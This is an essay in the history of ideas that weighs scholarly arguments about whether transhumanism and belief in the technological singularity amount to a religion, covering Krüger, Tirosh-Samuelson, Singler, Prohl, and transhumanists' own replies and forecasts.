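Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, an intellectual historian of Judaism at Arizona State University, is one of the most consistent defenders of the view that transhumanism is a religion. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), she argues that transhumanism puts religious themes into secular terms and credits technology with the power to bring salvation. She thinks this mixture suits what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas calls a "postsecular" age, in which religion has returned to public life in societies whose members thought they had outgrown it.

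Her history begins with the biologist Julian Huxley, whom she credits with coining the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Thirty years earlier he had published *Religion without Revelation*. Huxley rejected supernatural explanations but spoke freely of destiny and the sacred, and he wanted humanity to take charge of its own evolution. If Huxley founded transhumanism, it had religious ambitions from the start, but Krüger counts him only as a forerunner.

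Tirosh-Samuelson relies on an encyclopedia article by Gregory Alles for her definition of religion. She writes that world religions share at least some of these characteristics: belief in supernatural beings, a distinction between sacred and profane, rituals, a moral code, religious feelings, prayer, and a worldview with a way of life and a group to promote it. She then lists what transhumanism has in common with traditional religions. Transhumanists pursue perfection, want to rid society of poverty and sickness, expect the future to be better than the past, and long for transcendence. Like followers of the Western monotheisms, they look forward to an end of history, but they expect humans to bring it about by themselves.

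These two lists hardly overlap. A socialist party also wants to end poverty and believes in a better future. Transhumanism does have a worldview, a moral code and a group, but it has no prayer, and Tirosh-Samuelson says only that it will develop rituals eventually. It has no gods either, and in their place she cites the transhumanist Gregory Jordan, who expects beings that are "supernatural" in the sense of having the greatest powers possible in nature, which is close to the opposite of the word's usual meaning.

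Tirosh-Samuelson makes a better case by comparing transhumanism with new religious movements, which newspapers call cults. She uses Amarnath Amarasingam's description of such movements, which says that they serve individual needs, claim newly found or recovered knowledge, offer an ecstatic experience, and centre on a charismatic leader without whom they tend to fall apart. She casts Kurzweil as the leader and says that he cultivates a personal cult, but transhumanism had existed for decades before he became known in it. Horváth and Lovász (2026) point out another difficulty in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*. She also approves of Geraci's phrase "technoreligion for the masses", although a small circle with secret knowledge would not be trying to reach the masses.

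Tirosh-Samuelson calls transhumanists' effort to improve people in the present straightforwardly secular, and finds the religious themes in the hope of immortality inside computers. This distinction is close to Krüger's, and she too speaks of "technological" posthumanists, among whom she places Moravec, Minsky and Kurzweil. But she concludes that transhumanism as a whole functions as a religion "by all measures". Her evidence supports this at most for those who hope to live in computers. The philosopher Boris Rähme, whose view Horváth and Lovász report, similarly separates moderate from "profuse" transhumanists, but he calls transhumanism a secular ideology because most transhumanist writing contains nothing supernatural.

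Tirosh-Samuelson's ethical objections are independent of all this. She says that the effort to build faster, stronger and smarter people takes money from other ways of improving human life, and that it goes on at the American military's research agency and the National Science Foundation. One of its promoters at the foundation was William Bainbridge, a transhumanist and the sociologist whose theory of why people invent gods Geraci has used. She also compares transhumanists unfavourably with Mormons, who invest heavily in education and expect believers to serve others. Transhumanists talk about benefits to humanity, she writes, but have yet to turn the talk into social action.

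She also connects human enhancement with eugenics, which Huxley ardently supported; he presided over the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1964, long after its ideas had been discredited. Her last objection concerns freedom. Transhumanists call on people to take control of evolution, but in the future they describe, technology dictates the course and the human species ends by making itself obsolete. By 2017, in an essay that Horváth and Lovász discuss, she was calling the project self-contradictory and objecting that it ignores a truly transcendent reality, which is in principle unknowable. An atheist has no reason to accept that complaint, but could accept the others.

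Krüger makes several such criticisms, none of which requires a theory of religion. In Prohl's summary, the final chapter of his book accuses posthumanists of overlooking the economic conditions of their paradise, glorifying control and encouraging the loss of democratic rights. Perez and van Rijn add that he criticises posthumanists' links with eugenics and their naive belief that technical progress will make people equal.

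### Gnosis as an experience

Horváth and Lovász build on Tirosh-Samuelson but think that she and Rähme both neglect what transhumanists feel. They take their definition of religion from the American philosopher William James, who defined it as the feelings, acts and experiences of individuals in relation to whatever they consider divine. James gave mystical experience four marks: people cannot put it into words, it seems to give them knowledge, it soon passes, and they feel that a higher power has taken hold of them. Horváth and Lovász look for these marks in virtual reality, psychedelic drugs and medical treatment. James judged an experience by its effects on a person's life, so an artificial cause does not disqualify it. Horváth and Lovász call the resulting religiosity "technognostic", a blend of trust in human technology with a religious hope for transcendence.

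Krüger's argument against Gnosis was about the doctrine that the world is evil and the spirit imprisoned. Horváth and Lovász mean hidden knowledge that comes through an experience, which someone could have while loving both the body and the earth. They share his dislike of loose usage, and criticise the political philosopher Eric Voegelin for erasing the differences between movements by seeing world-denying Gnosticism in modern utopian politics of both the left and the right. Their article therefore does not undermine Krüger's argument, although their choice of word is likely to revive the confusion he tried to clear up.

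Horváth and Lovász have little evidence so far. It comes mainly from Mormon transhumanists whom the anthropologist Jon Bialecki studied. One of them said of an emergency during childbirth, "The machines brought my son life." She felt grateful to the machines and fond of them, and Horváth and Lovász see in this all the hallmarks of religious experience as James described it. But she had no trouble putting the experience into words, she already belonged to a religious group, and plenty of parents with no interest in transhumanism have been grateful to hospital equipment. The secular majority of transhumanists remains to be studied, as Horváth and Lovász acknowledge when they call for more fieldwork.

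### Singler among the hopeful and the frightened

Beth Singler, an anthropologist now at the University of Zurich, has done some of that fieldwork. In research published in 2019, she compared a transhumanist conference with LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning. She joined in the discussions at the conference and read the forum without posting. She studied people's anxieties, including what they feared, what form the fear took, and where in their culture it came from.

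A student philosophical society held the conference in an oak-panelled room at an old British university that Singler does not name. Most of the fifty or sixty people who came were young white men studying philosophy or science, and men outnumbered women by about four to one. One speaker, whom she calls E, wanted to end suffering by altering people so that they would be happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content. E replied that low mood goes with submission, so happier citizens would be more active and would upset the existing order. The talk then turned to posthumans leaving the earth behind to live among the stars. E told his listeners, many of them starting academic careers, that writing journal articles was not enough.

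Singler calls this "existential hope" and argues that it grows out of distress about the world as it is. The society's search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded to her like talk about God. When she said so in a group for newcomers, they strongly denied it.

Her example of "existential despair" is Roko's Basilisk, an argument that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in 2010. It concerns a future superintelligence that could end suffering and reasons as a strict utilitarian. Roko argued that such a machine would have to punish people who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it, since the threat of punishment would make people help. It might even punish the dead by simulating them and tormenting them for ever. Only people who had never heard the argument would be safe, so it is named after the basilisk, a monster that harms anyone who sees it. Yudkowsky banned the topic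 and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Other members recognised the argument as Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God is prudent because the possible loss from not believing is infinite, and some said they had heard it all before in Sunday school.

One banned post does not show how many people believed the argument, but the forum's 2016 survey offers firmer information. Of those who answered its question about religion, 84.2 per cent held no religious views, but only 29.9 per cent came from families without a religion. Noble left unexplained how an atheist could have inherited a Christian pattern. Many of these atheists had probably encountered religion at home, which could explain the inheritance, though the survey doesn't prove that they kept anything from it.

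Singler's observations provide some evidence of how audiences respond to promises like those in Moravec's books. Expecting a superintelligence gave some people hope and others dread, and both groups felt called to persuade others, give money or work on making AI safe. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, have a pledge to give at least a tenth of their income, which she compares to a secular tithe. Krüger also went beyond books by putting questions to Tipler and More, but he used what he learned to write a history of ideas.

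Observation also has limits. Nobody can check Singler's impressions of an anonymous conference, and one student society may be untypical. Being present also doesn't settle whether the religious pattern is the participants' or the observer's. The participants rejected her comparison with God, and she answers that transhumanists draw on religious language "perhaps unconsciously", which a historian could have said from written sources alone.

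Singler's work differs most from Krüger's in the fears it describes. Krüger's posthumanists fear what will happen without the machines. As Prohl summarises him, they expect life in the universe to perish and derive from this a duty to advance technology. Singler's subjects are often afraid of the machines themselves. When Boston Dynamics released a video in 2018 of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles, people on Twitter responded with alarm and with jokes about Skynet, the AI that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films. Singler adapts the anthropologist Mary Douglas's account of dirt as "matter out of place" and suggests that AI disturbs people as "mind out of place", a mind where they do not expect one.

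This works well for a robot that jumps like an athlete, but less well for the Basilisk, which frightened people because of what it might do to them. Even a good explanation of why people fear AI doesn't settle whether their fear is justified.

More recently, Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future. But delay is a weak sign of millenarianism, since engineers also pursue goals for decades and then reach them.

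### Krüger's refusal and Prohl's reply

In a chapter on secular progress and the religious expectation of salvation, Krüger declines to call posthumanism a religion. According to Perez and van Rijn, his reasons are that the movement is too varied and technology is too central to it. The directory at the front of his book shows this variety. It includes Zoltan Istvan, who ran for president of the United States in 2016; Kevin Warwick, who claimed to be the first cyborg in history because of an implanted chip; and the Church of Perpetual Life, which campaigns for cryonics and has ties to the food supplement trade.

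Variety alone is a weak reason to deny that transhumanism is a religion, since Christianity is varied too. But it is a reason not to give a single verdict on everyone from Istvan to Tipler, and some groups, such as that church, may be religious. Tirosh-Samuelson could reply to the point about technology, since she thinks transhumanists have replaced prayer with technology. Whether that makes them religious or shows that they are not depends again on the definition of religion.

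Krüger prefers to ask how these writers use the word "religion", which he puts in quotation marks. This question leads him to his three positions, whose holders use the word to draw or erase a border. He can also look for Christian ideas of history without first defining religion, because he only has to know what Christians taught. In the English edition the chapter is called *Secular Progress and Christian Salvation History*, which is narrower than the German title and closer to what he can show.

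Inken Prohl, a scholar of religion at Heidelberg, admires the book but thinks that Krüger's long discussion of whether the idea of progress is secular, secularised or religious leads back to the question of whether posthumanism is a religion. She proposes that scholars stop avoiding definitions, and she defines religion as imaginings that posit something otherworldly and draw their authority from it. She counts the superintelligence, the collective superhuman mind and the Omega Point as otherworldly, and therefore considers the posthumanist visions religious.

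Prohl believes the diagnosis shows that posthumanism is the theology, in the sense of the teaching of a particular faith, behind the excitement about AI and big data. This would explain why Krüger's criticisms resemble those of leading critics of the AI industry, who in her view are attacking the same faith in its applied form. She admits that the influence of posthumanist ideas on AI development needs better proof.

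The religious label also matters to the debate over posthumanism's treatment of women. Krüger compares the virtual paradise, with its eternal youth and superhuman playmates, to the heaven of gangsta rap, yet says he does not mean to call posthumanists enemies of women. Prohl asks what else they could be. She attributes their attitude toward women to religion, because ideas of salvation usually turn people away from the body, the emotions and other people, all traditionally associated with women. She suspects that this religious basis protects posthumanist visions from criticism and explains why so few people resist them.

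The argument relies too heavily on the definition. Krüger's posthumanists expect the superintelligence to run on machines in this universe. If an imagined future counts as another world, communism is a religion too. The argument about women is also hard to reconcile with the passage Prohl quotes, since a heaven full of youth, potency and sex does not turn away from the body. Krüger's point that nobody can yet check these prophecies is a simpler explanation for the immunity to criticism, and people may also be slow to criticise something that promises to make them rich.

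Perez and van Rijn find Krüger convincing and doubt that it matters much whether posthumanism is labelled a religion. They see more promise in comparing it with religious movements that also appeal to science, such as Transcendental Meditation and Raelism, whose followers believe that extraterrestrials created life on earth. Such comparisons could test existing theories about how science and religion mix, including Benjamin Zeller's scheme, in which new religions guide science, replace it or absorb it. This seems the better programme because it requires finding out what posthumanists believe and do, whereas a scholar who adopts Prohl's definition can decide whether posthumanism is a religion without studying any posthumanists.

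### One man, five verdicts

Kurzweil shows how much depends on the definition. The facts about him stay the same throughout.

| Definition of religion | Who uses it | Is Kurzweil's view religious? |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the features that world religions share | Tirosh-Samuelson | In part: he has a worldview and a final mind he would call God, but no prayer or ritual |
| A new religious movement with a leader, authoritative texts and a vision of salvation | Tirosh-Samuelson | Yes, if readers and admirers count as followers |
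| Imaginings that draw authority from another world | Prohl | Yes, if a future universe full of intelligence is another world |
| Belief in supernatural beings, or in impersonal processes with a moral purpose | Rähme | No, unless evolution, as he describes it, has such a purpose |
| Personal experience of something divine | Horváth and Lovász | Unclear, because a forecast is not an experience |

Kurzweil has also speculated in an interview with *Rolling Stone* about using technology to bring back his dead father. Tirosh-Samuelson connects this with the resurrection of the dead, a central teaching of rabbinic Judaism and Christianity, but grief would explain his speculation equally well. Krüger compares Kurzweil's prophecies with those of charismatic religious leaders, but he does not call transhumanism a religion.

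### Who cites whom

The reference lists show little contact between these scholars and Krüger, although they often seem to be answering one another. Tirosh-Samuelson's 2012 article cites five works by Geraci but none by Krüger or Noble, whose book had appeared fifteen years earlier. Singler's 2019 research cites Geraci but not Krüger, Noble or Tirosh-Samuelson. Horváth and Lovász cite Geraci and Tirosh-Samuelson but not Krüger. Krüger names none of these four scholars in his articles of 2005, 2021 and 2024, although the 2024 article cites other English-language work on religion and transhumanism, including books by Cole-Turner and Michael Burdett.

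The scholars writing in English had more to do with one another. Geraci first presented his contribution to the same issue of *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, at a workshop at Tirosh-Samuelson's university in April 2012. He and Singler were both keynote speakers at a 2018 symposium held by CenSAMM, a British centre for the study of apocalyptic movements, according to its programme, *Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypse*. Krüger's book existed only in German until 2021. This may explain part of the silence, but not all of it, since his article on Gnosis had been available in English since 2005.

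A reference list may leave out work its author has read. Krüger, for example, cut the bibliography for his 2019 book from well over fifty pages to his sources and the most important literature. Prohl's review cites Geraci, Tirosh-Samuelson and Singler alongside Krüger.

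## What transhumanists answer

No transhumanist appears to have replied to Krüger by name in print. They had little reason to object to his article on Gnosis, which defended posthumanists against European critics' charge of Gnosticism. Krüger published it in the journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank that Bostrom and Hughes had founded a year earlier. But transhumanists were already responding to readings of their movement as a religion before he began to write, because people inside and outside it kept comparing the singularity with the Rapture, when some Protestants expect Christ to take believers up to heaven.

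### Keeping the singularity natural

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) tried to settle the matter by definition. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence through technology and works to that end. He defined the singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event", explaining that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic. He also denied that the singularity was destined, saying that people had to make it happen. Krüger reads Vinge and Kurzweil, by contrast, as believing that it will occur in any case.

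Yudkowsky accepted religious people. Anyone who thought the singularity would set off Armageddon could join if they kept the two words distinct, mentioned the belief at most once and did not let it affect the engineering. He was strict about these conditions because he expected "a lot of loonies" once the idea became public.

Yudkowsky's rule keeps religion out of the mechanism but leaves the hope largely unchanged. He offers the prospect of "life without bound, without end" under the heading "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god. He also writes that people who picture the most intelligent being they can imagine start to reshape themselves in its image. Christians would recognise both ideas. But Revelation's readers can take God's goodwill for granted, whereas Yudkowsky accepts that Apotheosis may be unattainable, because superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of us and might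 break us up into spare atoms.

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he was religious. Yudkowsky said no and recommended that humanity treat religion like any other mistake, by saying "Oops" and getting on with life.

### Critics inside the movement

Other transhumanists attacked the apocalyptic tone of the singularity, and some attacked the idea as well. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick et al., 2013) collects comments first published around the end of the 1990s. Max More thought that the singularity's appeal, which owed something to Christian hopes, was a reason to examine it critically. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that machines would one day match humans but doubted that they would then change everything within weeks, since even a very fast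 mind has to run experiments, wait for the results, raise money and work with slower people.

The economist Robin Hanson saw "a fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a point beyond which the future is unknowable. In the same collection, Bostrom made the practical objection that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to bring about a good one rather than a bad one.

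These objections limit one of Krüger's better parallels. Kurzweil writes that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly. Krüger follows the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in comparing this with Anselm of Canterbury, who wrote in the eleventh century that he could not look into the light in which God dwells. The comparison works for Kurzweil and Vinge, but it depends on an unknowability that Hanson and Bostrom reject, though Bostrom still expects superintelligence.

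In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) complains that people use "singularity" confusedly in many senses, and he drops it in favour of more precise terms such as "intelligence explosion". In 2024 Krüger cited Bostrom, More and the Australian science fiction author Damien Broderick to show how uncomfortable the religious associations make secular transhumanists, but his quotations need correcting.

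| Writer | Krüger's quotation | The original |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | "unholy alliance of techno-utopias with religious-eschatological elements" | "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations" |
| More | "orgiastic blend of technological utopias with Christian apocalypticism" | "combines ultimate technological excitement with the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes" |
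| Broderick | a remark that talk of an unpredictable future ends inquiry as "the Will of God" does | the remark is by Anders Sandberg, another transhumanist, and Broderick is quoting him |

Bostrom's and More's words were probably translated into German and back into English. More's meaning survives fairly well, since he also calls the singularity "the ultimate technological orgasm", but Bostrom's is more distorted. Krüger says Bostrom argues "vehemently" for avoiding the word "singularity", while the original is a dry aside, mainly about clarity.

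Broderick's position also differs from the one Krüger gives him. He called the appeal of one version of the singularity, in which people turn into something unknowable, "crypto-mystical" and "pseudo-religious". He expected technical progress to accelerate into what he called the Spike, and thought science might deliver what religions had only preached. But he admits in *Excerpts from The Spike* that extending a curve into the future is "nothing but guesswork and faith".

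### Those who accept the connection

Kurzweil distances himself from religion less than any of these writers. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined that term and Yudkowsky gave it its activist meaning. Kurzweil uses it more loosely. In the chapter reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near*, a singularitarian is someone who understands the singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life". This definition doesn't require the action that Yudkowsky's does, but Kurzweil adds that understanding the singularity changes one's view of life in general. That sounds rather like conversion, though people who take climate change seriously might describe themselves in the same way.

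Kurzweil told a journalist that the comparison with religion is incorrect, because religions arose before science and rest on faith. In the book, however, he writes that the singularity "will ultimately infuse the universe with spirit". He means that intelligence, creativity and the ability to love will spread through matter, so he remains a materialist of sorts. The Mormon Transhumanist Association also quotes the sentence on its page *Ray Kurzweil on Accelerating Change*, where the related quotations include one from a former president of the Mormon church.

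Lincoln Cannon, one of that association's founders, welcomes the resemblance. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (2014), he cites Kurzweil as evidence that religion is evolving and not dying out. He notes that Kurzweil was already a successful inventor but became famous as a thinker only after he began writing about spiritual machines and God. This may show only that such language sells, and Cannon allows that Kurzweil may be an atheist or agnostic. His objection to the secular habit of treating "religious" as a criticism is more interesting. A Mormon transhumanist can agree with nearly everything Krüger says about Christian ideas of history without feeling a need to reply.

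Tipler went further in a 2013 interview that Krüger quotes, describing the final state of the universe as "outside the natural world", the reverse of Yudkowsky's definition. He regards the technological singularity as a small event that the cosmic singularity makes necessary, because flesh cannot survive the end of the universe and life must move into machines before then. Tipler calls himself a "fundamentalist physicist", and Krüger takes him to mean it without irony.

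*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, replies to the philosopher Émile Torres, who groups transhumanism with six related movements, including effective altruism, and regards them as dangerous. The writer accepts the label of religion for the sake of argument and denies that it does any harm. The writer argues that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and is "all for religion" if working together for a better world is enough to make one.

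### Krüger's answer

Krüger's three-position model can explain transhumanists' denials without deciding who is right. In this model, secular transhumanists and traditional theologians need each other to keep science and faith separate. Yudkowsky fits half of this very well, since he says openly that he is trying to keep the word clean, but he was protecting it from mystics and cranks, not theologians. More and Hanson fit less well because they objected to particular predictions, for reasons that would apply even if Christianity had never existed.

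Krüger's second charge is that Hughes and Bostrom gave transhumanism a secular ancestry in 2004 and 2005 by naming Condorcet, La Mettrie, J. B. S. Haldane, J. D. Bernal and Julian Huxley as forerunners without concrete evidence. He calls this ancestry an invented tradition, the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for a recent practice that people present as old.

Huxley is the best test of this. In 1957 he proposed "transhumanism" as the name for a new belief, that humanity can transcend itself as a species, with "man remaining man". That is some concrete evidence, and Krüger's statement is too strong in his case. But a shared word does not show that the movement descends from Huxley. Krüger starts it in California with FM-2030, Leary and Ettinger, and anyone who starts it with Huxley has to show that they, or More after them, took the idea from him. Huxley's phrase also fits only what Krüger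 calls transhumanism, because it leaves no room for machines that succeed us.

Huxley is an awkward ancestor for secular transhumanists because in 1959 he wrote the introduction to the English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man* by Teilhard, a Jesuit whom the secular histories pass over. Tracing the movement back to Huxley therefore soon leads to Teilhard. Krüger could have made more of this, because it supports his view that the border is a later construction.

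Hughes was happy to see religion in transhumanism's future. He expected groups within all the world's faiths to work enhancement technologies into their theologies, producing many kinds of "trans-spirituality" (Hughes 2007). He pointed out that Christian sects share no core doctrine, not even the divinity of Christ, which makes it hard to claim that Christianity as such rules transhumanism out.

### Whether the origin matters

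Suppose Krüger is right about where the singularity came from. A transhumanist can still reply that the origin of a belief does not make it false. This disposes of the following argument:

1. The belief in a coming superintelligence derives from Christian expectations about the end of history.
2. Those expectations are false.
3. Therefore no superintelligence will come.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can reach a true belief through a mistaken one. Johannes Kepler put the sun at the centre of the planets partly because he saw it as an image of God the Father. An atheist who thinks Kepler was wrong about God still has to admit that the planets orbit the sun.

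A more careful critic would argue about evidence instead:

1. Believers would expect a superintelligence whether or not one was coming, because their culture or their fear of death inclines them to.
2. They have no independent evidence that one is coming.
3. Therefore their expectation gives nobody else a reason to share it.

This is a much better argument, though it leads only to doubt, not denial. Krüger's history lends some support to the first premise but can't support the second, which is a matter for computer scientists and philosophers. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) defend the second premise in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. They find no rational argument or observation in favour of the singularity and conclude that its believers are fideists, people who rely on faith alone. Krüger cites a later version of their paper as an example of work that is sometimes "undifferentiated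 and polemical", but they raise the question that a cultural history has to leave open. They wrote more than a decade before the chatbots that Krüger discusses in 2024, so they had far less to observe.

Transhumanists can answer the second premise with Good's argument that a machine cleverer than any human could design an even better one, since design is intellectual work. This argument does not depend on Christianity. Bostrom takes it up and adds that the case for superintelligence need not rest on extrapolating curves. The argument is weakest on how large each improvement would be and how fast it would come. Max More observed that humans already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to make themselves smarter.

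The origin of an idea matters most when its believers have no argument comparable to Good's. Kurzweil gives no engineering reason why the universe should end up infused with spirit, so Krüger's history may well be the best explanation of why he believes it. Tipler does give reasons, and physicists can check them. His Omega Point theory requires the universe to collapse eventually, but since 1998 astronomers have had evidence that its expansion is speeding up. That evidence counts against the theory far more than its debt to Teilhard does.

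### The record of forecasts

Krüger says in his 2021 article that he is not assessing whether the singularity is feasible, but he doesn't quite keep to this. He half-jokingly proposes a "Law of Increasing Disappointment", which says that only the predictions in transhumanism grow exponentially. In 2024 he added that people would probably soon regard the idea of a single AI that solves everything as a relic, because companies and governments were building many systems for different purposes.

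Krüger is right that there are many systems. But I. J. Good's scenario begins when a machine can design its own successor, and competition before that point does not rule out one system pulling far ahead afterward. Not all transhumanists expected a single machine, either. Max More imagined superintelligences joining a wider economy, while Nick Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent ones.

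Krüger first cites Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on the failure of forecasts. In a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality is a Dead Idea", she reported that almost all the futurists she had looked at expected immortality within their own lifetimes, at around the age of 70. Krüger takes this account from a book by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Moravec, born in 1948, fits the pattern because, according to Krüger, he expected uploading to be available in 2018. Kurzweil, born in the same year, will be 97 in 2045, his predicted date for the singularity, which may be why he takes vitamin pills. Moravec and Minsky both later put superhuman AI no earlier than 2050, when Minsky would have been 123.

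Krüger's other evidence is *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. He says that they analysed 257 dated predictions, but only 95 of the 257 predictions they collected gave a date for human-level AI. Both experts and laypeople most often chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead, which confirms Bostrom's impression that AI always seems to be about two decades away. But when Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancy, they found no sign of the pattern Maes described. Krüger himself notes that she was concerned with immortality rather than AI in general.

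Bostrom suggests that forecasters like to predict things twenty years ahead because that is near enough to attract attention, far enough off to allow for unknown breakthroughs, and about as long as many of them have left in their careers. Krüger quotes part of this passage but not the warning that follows it, that past over-optimism does not show that AI is impossible.

Kurzweil has kept the same dates since 2005; repeatedly postponing them would have been a bad sign. By then he had predicted human-level AI for 2029. In his latest book, the subject of The New Republic's *The Prophet*, he still expects us to extend our minds "many millions-fold by 2045". He may be wrong about both, but neither forecast has failed yet.

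Krüger's scepticism is better supported on the question of living for ever in a computer. He recalls that transhumanists around 2000 expected quick solutions to everything, and says that by the end of the decade they could see that immortality for the mind was not close. He speculates that the singularity then came as a relief, since a superintelligence would work out the details for them. However, Yudkowsky wrote his principles in 2000 and Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, so disappointment at the end of the decade may help to explain why the idea spread, but not why Yudkowsky and Kurzweil took it up.
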